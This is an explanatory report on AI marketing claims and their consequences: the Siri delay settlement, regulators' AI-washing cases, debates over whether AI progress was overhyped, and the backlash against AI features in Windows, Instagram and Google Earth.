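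The standard payment is $25 a phone, but it could rise to as much as $95 if few people claim, or fall if many do. TidBITS's *Apple Settles "More Personalized" Siri Delay Lawsuit for $250 Million* (2026) calculates that just under $174 million would be left to pay buyers after legal fees of up to $70 million and other costs.

| Phones claimed for | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
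| 37 million | 100% | $4.70 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 |
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 |

In November, the buyers' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61.06, the amount the buyers' expert estimated they had overpaid. If so, the owners of more than nine in ten eligible phones will get nothing. A claim rate that low would be normal for such cases. In an earlier settlement over slowed-down iPhones, which also paid $25 a phone, only 3.6% of those eligible claimed.

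Five of the people who had sued objected that the settlement ignored large differences between buyers' claims. The judge disagreed because the promised Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone. The settlement therefore treats someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in June 2024, before the commercials, the same as someone who saw them and then bought an iPhone 16. This is only roughly fair, but sorting 37 million purchases by motive would cost more than most of the claims are worth.

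### Boasts, facts and promises

American advertising law allows puffery, which is opinion so vague that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact, such as "the best coffee in town." Sellers need evidence for a claim that customers can test, such as "keeps coffee hot for 12 hours," before the advertisement runs. Courts and regulators consider the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a true footnote may not make up for a misleading headline.

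A promise about the future is harder to judge, because missing the date doesn't by itself make the promise deceptive. The judgment depends on whether the company had good reason to believe the promise when it made it, and whether buyers understood that it was a promise.

Apple's 2024 press release contained all three kinds of statement. "This is AI as only Apple can deliver it" is a boast that nobody could prove false. The caption describing what Siri "can now" do is a factual claim. The statement that Siri "will be able to" understand the screen "over time" is a promise with no date. The Ramsey commercial blurred the difference between a factual claim and a promise by showing a person using a future feature as though it already worked.

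The National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews advertisements on behalf of the industry. It examined an "Available Now" banner on Apple's website. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) describes the banner as appearing without qualification above the descriptions of the features. Some of those features arrived in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, and the new Siri had not arrived. In April 2025, the Division found that Apple had lacked support for the claims when it first made them, and that footnotes and small print did not fix the problem. It recommended that Apple change the wording or drop it.

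Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would comply, according to MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025). Apple had already removed the banner in late March, six months after the phones went on sale. The Division can't impose fines or order refunds, but it can refer a company that ignores it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

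### Government cases against AI washing

The FTC announced five cases in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against businesses that sold supposedly AI-powered ways to make money from online shops. A fourth was against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and a substitute for a human lawyer. The FTC said DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and the FTC made the order final in February 2025.

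The fifth case was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews with no basis in anyone's experience. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, saying the original complaint was legally inadequate and the order burdened AI innovation. The case was about what customers might do with a tool that worked, so cancelling the order wasn't a retreat on overselling. Earlier in 2025, under the same leadership, the FTC had acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general text. Workado had to stop making claims it couldn't support, but paid no fine.

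The Securities and Exchange Commission protects investors, so its cases depend on what a company told its investors or clients. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Delphia had said its models learned from clients' data when they did not.

In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto said the system had eliminated the need for people to take orders. According to the SEC, human workers had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Presto settled without paying a penalty.

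Apple also faces a lawsuit from shareholders, who alleged in June 2025 that false statements about Siri had hurt the share price. The $250 million settlement doesn't cover their claims.

### An edited demonstration and a failed gadget

Google published a video in December 2023 to introduce Gemini, its new family of models. In the video, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures while Gemini comments aloud, apparently in real time. Google wrote in the video's description that it had shortened Gemini's answers and reduced the waiting time, but did not mention that there had been no spoken conversation. It told Bloomberg that it had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts.

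In Google's video, Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few silent gestures. Google's own blog post shows that someone gave it pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and added, "Hint: it's a game." Gemini gave the right answer, but the problem it solved was much easier than the one shown in the video. By spring 2025, Google's Gemini app could discuss live video from a phone's camera, so the feature did arrive, but well after the video had shown it.

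The startup Humane did ship its AI Pin, a small computer that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. It was meant to replace many uses of a phone and cost $699, plus $24 a month. Even the launch video of November 2023 contained an error. The pin's answer to a question about where to see the next total solar eclipse, in April 2024, was Australia and East Timor, but the eclipse would cross North America.

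Reviewers who received Humane's AI Pin in April 2024 found it slow, prone to overheating and often wrong. The Verge reported that from May to August, customers returned more pins than they bought. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and the pins lost their connection to Humane's servers at the end of the month. Humane offered refunds only to people whose pins had shipped within the previous 90 days.

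The iPhone buyers were much better off. Their phones did everything else they had bought them for, and the missing feature eventually arrived. Humane's customers had bought a device that was useless without its AI, from a company that didn't survive long enough to improve it.

### Are the penalties large enough?

Apple's $250 million settlement over the delayed Siri is small for the company. KQED's *Apple to Pay $95 Million to Settle Lawsuit Accusing Siri of Eavesdropping*, about an earlier case, put Apple's profits since September 2014 at $705 billion, or roughly $190 million a day. The $250 million therefore equals about a day and a third of average profit. It comes to $6.74 for each eligible phone, compared with the $61.06 that the buyers' expert thought the advertising was worth.

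The expert estimated what buyers would pay for the feature, not what Apple earned by advertising it. Treating that estimate as Apple's earnings would imply that the advertisements paid for themselves nine times over, but the basic iPhone 16 went on sale at the same $799 as the previous year's model. Any gain to Apple would have come mostly from selling more phones or selling them sooner, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

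The settlement may matter more for encouraging other lawyers to sue. When the terms came out, the buyers' law firms valued their work at $11.9 million at normal hourly rates, and they may ask for up to $70 million. A firm that expects a return like that can afford to lose some cases. Loeb & Loeb, which advises companies on advertising, warns that bullish AI claims could bring "significant financial exposure". By comparison, the FTC's and SEC's AI penalties of a few hundred thousand dollars can hurt a startup but would hardly matter to a large technology company.

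Customers can also punish a company by leaving, as they did with Humane, but this works badly when the product has many other uses. Apple told the court that people buy iPhones for reasons unrelated to Siri. For the same reason, few of them will switch phones because Siri is late.

Companies have reasonable grounds for announcing features early. Siri can act inside another company's app only if that company adapts the app, so outside developers need to know what is coming months ahead. Buyers who keep a phone for years may want to know what it will probably do later, and a company that stays silent until everything works can seem to have fallen behind. A strict rule against showing unfinished work would also push companies to hide their plans from the people best able to find problems.

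These are good reasons to brief developers and to tell customers what is planned, with honest dates and a clear statement that the feature isn't available yet. They don't justify a television commercial that shows the feature already working. Apple could have advertised only the features the iPhone 16 had in September 2024 and kept the Siri demonstration for its developers' conference.

Apple was more cautious the second time. When it announced Siri AI in June 2026, developers could install a test version the same day, and users got the beta about three months later. The reason may have been the lawsuit, the embarrassment of 2025, or that the software was ready to show.

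## Was AI itself oversold, or only the products?

Apple advertised a Siri that it could not yet ship, and Google's AI Overviews gave some people false medical advice. Such failures don't prove that the industry has exaggerated what AI can do in general, though many people think they do. Testing that claim requires comparing what people predicted for the best models with what those models went on to do.

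The word "AI" makes the two claims easy to confuse. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, recalls in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) that people used to call working systems "machine learning" and keep "artificial intelligence" for things computers could not yet do. Since about 2022, "AI" has covered spam filters, the strongest models and systems that nobody has built. Companies can therefore use a mathematical breakthrough to sell a phone assistant, while critics can dismiss the breakthrough by pointing to the assistant's failings. Karpf, a sceptic, wrote in September 2026 that AI isn't vaporware (a product that a company announces and never delivers), but that the promised AI future is.

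The sceptics' case looked strongest in the summer of 2025, when three pieces of evidence came out within six weeks.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert on any subject. Users soon shared examples of its elementary mistakes. A new router, which chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned before answering, malfunctioned on launch day. Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose manner many people liked, but brought it back for paying customers after protests.

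The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" a few days after its release. He had argued for years that making language models bigger would not make them reliable. If the industry's most eagerly awaited model was only a modest improvement, he had good reason to think the approach was reaching its limits.

The launch was a poor test of that idea. Some of the complaints were about the router or the loss of GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about the best GPT-5 could do. OpenAI had also released several stronger models since GPT-4, which made the step to GPT-5 look small. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's previous best model, which was in line with the existing trend.

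Altman oversold GPT-5, but its critics were wrong to conclude that the technology had stopped improving. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, since the Princeton researchers found that agents' consistency hardly changed as their accuracy rose.

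### The report that 95% of company pilots failed

Later that August, *The GenAI Divide* became famous for its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report came from NANDA, a project with roots in the MIT Media Lab that builds infrastructure for networks of AI agents. According to Fortune (2025), investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole and sold shares, although it did not quite make that claim.

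According to an appendix to the MIT NANDA report, the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations or business units, surveyed 153 leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. But they did not show how they derived the 95% figure from this material. Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, read the report several times and could not work out how they did it. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes his criticism at length.

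The closest figure Werbach found was that 5% had "successfully implemented" custom AI tools. Success there meant a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved a little money would count as a failure. The appendix instead defines success as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets.

The 5% may not be a share of pilots. The report's chart shows 20% of organisations piloting a custom tool and 5% succeeding. If both are shares of the same group, a quarter of the pilots succeeded. Raynovich complains that the report never makes this clear. Few headlines mentioned the chart's 40% success figure for general-purpose language models.

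NANDA also had an interest in the result. Its report urges companies to stop buying "static tools" and work with vendors of custom systems that learn, a market close to its own work. Raynovich's firm has the opposite interest because it sells a database of AI success stories, which he admits is biased towards success.

Other surveys give very different numbers, mostly because they set a different bar.

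| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA, 2025 | Interviewees and 153 surveyed leaders | Custom tool with a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit | 5% |
| Wharton, 2025 | About 800 senior leaders at large US companies | Any positive return, in the leader's view | About 75% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Any effect on the whole organisation's operating profit | 37% |
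| McKinsey, 2026 | The same people | At least 5% of operating profit, and "significant" value | 6% |

The interviews for Wharton (2025) took place in June and July 2025, just before the NANDA report appeared. The study counted a wider range of benefits than that report did, including individual productivity. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reports that 88% of the leaders planned to spend more on AI in the next year. Many of them presumably had a say in the spending they were judging, so the 75% figure is probably too high.

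The survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), is more informative because it applies both a loose and a strict test to the same people. Its 6% is close to NANDA's 5%, and McKinsey could have announced that AI fails to transform 94% of organisations. Neither of its profit figures had risen in a year, even though more organisations were using AI widely. So NANDA's headline was unsupported, but large profits from AI were rare and remained so in mid-2026. The models may not have been good enough for the work, or the companies may not have learned to use them, and a survey of profits can't show which.

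### The programmers who worked more slowly

The third piece of evidence, a trial METR published in July 2025, was much better research. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects they already knew well. They listed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, the programmers might have saved AI for their hardest tasks, which would have made it look slow.

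The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. This casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much AI helps them, including McKinsey's, in which 80% of respondents said it had made them more productive.

A trial of sixteen people using early-2025 tools can't show how AI affects programmers in general, and the plausible slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, the trial's main AI code editor. The only participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster. People who know a project thoroughly may also gain the least from AI help.

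METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since both uncertainty ranges extend to 9% more time. But METR (2026) warned in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because programmers had begun to avoid working without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One said AI could cut certain jobs from 20 hours to two.

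A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if programmers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5%, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI cuts to two hours each. Over all ten, AI reduces the work from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial records a saving of 5%. METR thinks the bias is limited, because only a minority of programmers and tasks are missing, but it regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people.

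*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed these data and estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall, and by 12% on tasks where programmers had predicted a large benefit. The programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much.

By spring 2026, people were reporting far larger gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

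A newer experiment avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between models, but the experiment covered a single task, and nobody worked without AI.

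The 19% slowdown was therefore a sound finding about particular people and tools, but it soon went out of date. It's still a good reason to distrust anyone's account of how much time AI saves them, though it's weak evidence about the AI of late 2026.

### Who predicted too much?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that forecasters generally underestimated AI progress, the opposite of what we would expect if people had exaggerated AI's abilities in general. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

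| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
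| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had expected more than most people on both tests and still guessed far too low.

Company leaders were the main group that overestimated AI progress, and they did so only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Apple suggested that the new Siri would arrive within about a year, and it took 27 months, which is not unusually late by that standard. A threefold delay is a small error in a forecast about a whole technology, but it is serious for someone who has already paid for the phone.

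Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, was scoring some of his own forecasts, and chose which ones to discuss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked another set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found most of the medians fairly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That median was already higher than Todd's forecast for 2026, so some people did see the progress coming. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 points too low. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong, but neither set of forecasts suggests widespread exaggeration of what models would be able to do.

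People have tended to underestimate how well models would do on tests, but many managers overestimated how quickly their own organisations would change. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said that it had, while 39% expected cuts in the following year. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect yet on economic output or employment.

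### What the strongest models did in 2026

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd himself put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected such progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

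In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of the Millennium Prize problems, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed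 the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

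### Why phones did not improve at the same rate

The AI that garbles a headline on a phone is very different from the AI a laboratory uses to work on a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis. The phone relies on a small on-device model that must write each summary within moments, whereas the laboratory can run its best model for days with an expert guiding it. Improvements do eventually reach cheaper models, but someone who judges AI by a free feature is usually judging a weaker model with less computing time.

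The kind of task matters as much as the size of the model. If a computer can check the answers, developers can train a model on millions of problems and reward only correct solutions. The checker also helps when people use the model. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. With 500 attempts, the chance that at least one works is over 99%, and the checker can pick it out. Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts works, is a generous measure that makes demonstrations misleading, but it is the relevant measure for a mathematician with a proof checker.

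No comparable checker exists for a summary of a friend's message, because no program can determine for certain whether the summary will mislead the reader. The phone shows its first attempt, so the user sees every failure. A model that fails 1% of the time therefore irritates the phone's owner, even though the same failure rate would be excellent for a mathematician.

Most of the evidence of rapid progress comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. AI may be improving quickly at messier work too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

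Even a company with an excellent model may get little from it until it changes how people work. If an insurer's staff draft letters in half the time but every letter still waits three days for a manager's approval, customers are unlikely to notice the difference. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly three-quarters of the organisations that profited most from AI had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. The redesign may not have caused the profits, since well-run companies may be better at both. McKinsey also earns money advising on such changes. About one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI.

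### Is AI a "normal technology"?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, developed a general theory of this slowness in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through ordinary institutions, and that people can remain in control of it. They don't use the word to mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

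Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps: researchers invent a method, developers build it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work to benefit from them. Each step takes its own time, so a leap in a model's test scores does little to shorten the later ones. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way their staff worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and users will demand evidence of safety.

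The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its main objection is that AI research can escape most of these limits. A laboratory doesn't have to persuade hospitals or regulators before it uses its own model to write code and run experiments. Unlike electricity, AI could help to improve itself in this way. If each better model speeds up work on the next, abilities could grow very far before the rest of the economy has adapted.

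The two sides disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. In a joint essay from November 2025, members of both sides agreed that AI would probably soon master most existing benchmarks but might still regularly fail at everyday tasks. They also agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone built and deployed a system that could do everything people can.

Evidence since then gives each side some support. The flat profit figures in McKinsey's survey fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while METR's finding at Anthropic fits their opponents' view. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Todd reports an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, though the estimate comes from the people who wrote that scenario. The main open question is whether faster progress on checkable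 tasks will carry over to the rest of research, such as choosing problems worth working on. Disappointing phone features can't answer this, because neither side's argument depends on them.

### Do bad features make people underrate AI?

Some people who expect rapid change from AI worry that everyday products make it hard to see. In a widely read February 2026 essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued that most people judge AI by free tools that lag well behind the best ones. If so, someone whose phone gets the news wrong may dismiss warnings about powerful AI as marketing, and may oppose rules or ignore preparations that the strongest models' abilities would justify.

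The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested all of it. A good test would randomly assign people to use either a poor AI feature or a strong model for several weeks, then ask both groups what the best AI can do, how fast it is improving and how dangerous it might become. Comparing the opinions of users and non-users wouldn't be enough, because people who already think little of AI are less likely to try the better tools.

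Todd's results suggest that bad features are at most part of the explanation. AI researchers knew far more than an ordinary phone owner about what the best models could do, yet their median forecast for a major mathematical result was almost 30 years too late. Superforecasters, who study a question before they answer it, did no better overall than the public. Todd blames his own errors partly on doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

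Low expectations of AI also may not lead to low concern about it. Someone who has seen an AI Overview give dangerous medical advice may think AI is stupid and still want the government to restrict it. The bad advice would then make them worry less about extremely capable AI but more about companies that put unreliable AI everywhere.

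## Why did people object to AI features in software they already used?

Several of the AI features that drew the loudest protests between 2024 and 2026 worked roughly as their makers had said they would. People objected because companies had added them to familiar software without asking, or had built them on other people's photographs. The longest of these disputes was over Microsoft Windows.

### Recall and its redesign

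Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of laptops with chips designed to run AI models. Recall takes pictures of the screen at intervals, and a model on the laptop analyses them. The owner can then search for something they saw last week, such as a slide from an online course, without remembering which app or website it was in. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) likens this to a "photographic memory" and stresses that the pictures never leave the laptop.

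Privacy and security experts raised concerns about Microsoft's Recall feature before Copilot+ laptops went on sale, according to CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs*. Storing Recall's screenshots on the laptop keeps them from Microsoft, but a thief, a controlling partner or malware could still go through them after getting into the laptop. The screenshots also capture a lot that the owner never meant to keep, including other people's private messages.

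In early June, Microsoft changed Recall to stay off unless the user turned it on. It also encrypted the index that makes the pictures searchable, and required users to identify themselves through Windows Hello, its sign-in system, before searching. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft decided to give Recall first to its volunteer testers, known as Windows Insiders. They got it on 22 November, when Microsoft published *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers* reports that by then users could also uninstall Recall completely.

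These changes affected who decides whether Recall runs and who can see what it has stored, but didn't make it better at finding things. An employer, for example, can block Recall on employees' laptops but can't switch it on for them.

### Copilot buttons and the "agentic OS"

Microsoft began adding buttons for Copilot, its AI assistant, across Windows in 2025, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Is Cutting Copilot Clutter in Windows 11*. The buttons appeared in the screenshot tool, the photo viewer and Notepad, which for decades had been little more than a plain text editor.

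On 10 November 2025, Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, posted on X that "Windows is evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. More than 400 people replied, almost all of them unfavourably, before he turned off comments, according to The Stack's *We have work to do admits Windows president after agentic fury*. Tom's Hardware's *Windows boss posts lacklustre response to agentic OS backlash* reports that many asked why Microsoft hadn't first dealt with old complaints about poor performance and an inconsistent interface. A few days later, Davuluri replied that the company knew it had work to do, including on "inconsistent dialogs", as quoted in Windows Central's *Windows president addresses current state of Windows 11 after AI backlash*.

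Much of this anger was about priorities. Someone whose file search takes ten seconds may resent even a good new assistant, because Microsoft's engineers could have worked on the search instead.

### How "slop" became a protest

In December 2025, the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year. According to Push Square's *Microsoft CEO Really Wants You to Stop Calling Generative AI 'Slop'* (2026), it defined the word as "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity with AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a year-end post that people needed to "get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication". Wilkins mocked the line in *Microsoft CEO Begs Users to Stop Calling It "Slop"*.

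The post had the opposite effect. "Microslop" was trending on X within the first days of January, according to Windows Central's *"Microslop" trends on social media* (2026). Know Your Meme's *Microslop* traces the nickname back to 2005, but few people had used it against the company's AI before. Microsoft banned the word from its official Copilot server on the chat platform Discord. According to *Microslop* (2026), an article in the magazine Computer Active, users found ways around the ban, and Microsoft lifted it but moderated the server more strictly.

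The insult "slop" had changed its meaning. Merriam-Webster's definition is about bad output, whereas people who write "Microslop" are usually attacking a company for pushing AI at them, whether the output is good or bad. The complaint isn't always about an AI feature. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* reports that people used the word in October 2026 after a Microsoft executive said that AI had helped the Windows design team "accelerate significantly".

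### Fewer buttons, more AI

On 20 March 2026, Davuluri said in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026) that the company would reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with the Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. This was one of seven immediate changes. The others included fewer automatic restarts and a taskbar that people could move to the side of the screen, which Microsoft described as one of users' top requests. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) says the letter followed months of criticism over buggy updates as well as unwanted AI. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* describes the rollback as the company's second retreat on AI in a month.

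Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), a progress report from 31 July, says that the company had been simplifying AI in the built-in apps, but that many of the year's improvements had reached only testers and would start reaching more users in the autumn.

In August, Microsoft disabled Ask Copilot, an optional replacement for the search box on the taskbar. A small group, mostly business customers, had been testing it. Microsoft said the removal was temporary and would help it "incorporate your feedback", but didn't say what the feedback was. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* gives another reason for the removal, Microsoft's merger of its consumer and business Copilot apps, so this isn't clearly a victory for the critics.

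Two months later, Microsoft announced that it would remove eight Copilot commands from File Explorer, the Windows program for browsing files. They included commands to summarise a document and to compare several documents. *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the functions remain available elsewhere.

At the IFA electronics fair in September, Microsoft said it still wanted to build AI more deeply into Windows (Claessens, 2026, *Microsoft veut moins de boutons Copilot dans Windows 11*). The plans involve more processing on the computer itself and tighter limits on what agents may do. Microsoft has agreed to make AI less visible in Windows, but has conceded almost nothing on how much of it there will be. This should please people who disliked the clutter, but it offers little to those who object to having AI in their operating system.

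### Two features that lasted days

On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI assistant. One of its features let people tag any public Instagram account and generate AI images of that account's owner (Moon, 2026, *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*). Meta had included every public account automatically, so owners had to learn that the feature existed before they could opt out.

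Users began to share instructions for opting out (AsiaOne, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, 2026). The talent agency CAA joined the outcry (Lindsay, *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash*, 2026), as did SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which told members on 9 July to opt out and said that nothing less than "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was acceptable. Meta dropped the feature the next day but kept the image generator. It said in a statement that it had wanted to give people control over the use of their public content, and that the feature had "missed the mark" (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026).

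Meta's explanation doesn't fit the design well. A company that mainly wanted to give people control would have asked them first. But a feature like this is almost useless if only a few accounts take part, and most people would never have looked for a setting that let strangers make pictures of them.

Later that month, Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth, its map of the world built from satellite and aerial photographs. Users could zoom in on a place, describe a change and get a realistic picture of the result within seconds. Google suggested using the feature to "bring history to life" or give a favourite place a makeover, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google Earth removes artificial intelligence image generation feature*.

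Journalists and investigators use Google Earth to check whether a photograph from a war zone shows what someone claims. They were furious that its new AI tool could produce fakes. The investigator Henk van Ess complained that Google had added "a button that makes things up" to the thing people check against. The news agency AFP tried the tool and got convincing fake satellite views of an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia and floods across Bangladesh, as The Straits Times' *'Irresponsible': Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) reports.

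Google first replied that every image carried an invisible watermark and that its rules forbade misinformation. Neither would help someone who saw a screenshot on social media, because they wouldn't see the watermark and the person posting the fake wouldn't care about the rules. On 31 July, one day after the launch, Google withdrew the button while it worked on "stronger guardrails". It said that professionals had found the button useful, but that some of the images people were sharing appeared to break its policies.

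People can still make fake satellite pictures without the button. An altered image of a destroyed American base had already drawn millions of views early in the war with Iran. But Google's tool made such fakes quicker to produce, and they would be harder to spot because it started from real terrain and buildings.

### Kinds of objection

Meta and Google both withdrew their features for reasons other than poor performance. Better images would have made both problems worse, because a realistic fake of a stranger does more harm than an unconvincing one.

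| Objection | Example | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | AI Overviews that give wrong medical advice | Yes |
| Imposition | Copilot buttons in Notepad | A little |
| Consent and privacy | Recall's pictures of the screen, Meta's use of Instagram photos | No |
| Price | Copilot added to a subscription that then costs more | Partly |
| Harm to creative work | Summaries that keep readers away from publishers' websites | No, it could make things worse |
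| Misuse by others | Fake satellite pictures from Google Earth | No, it could make things worse |

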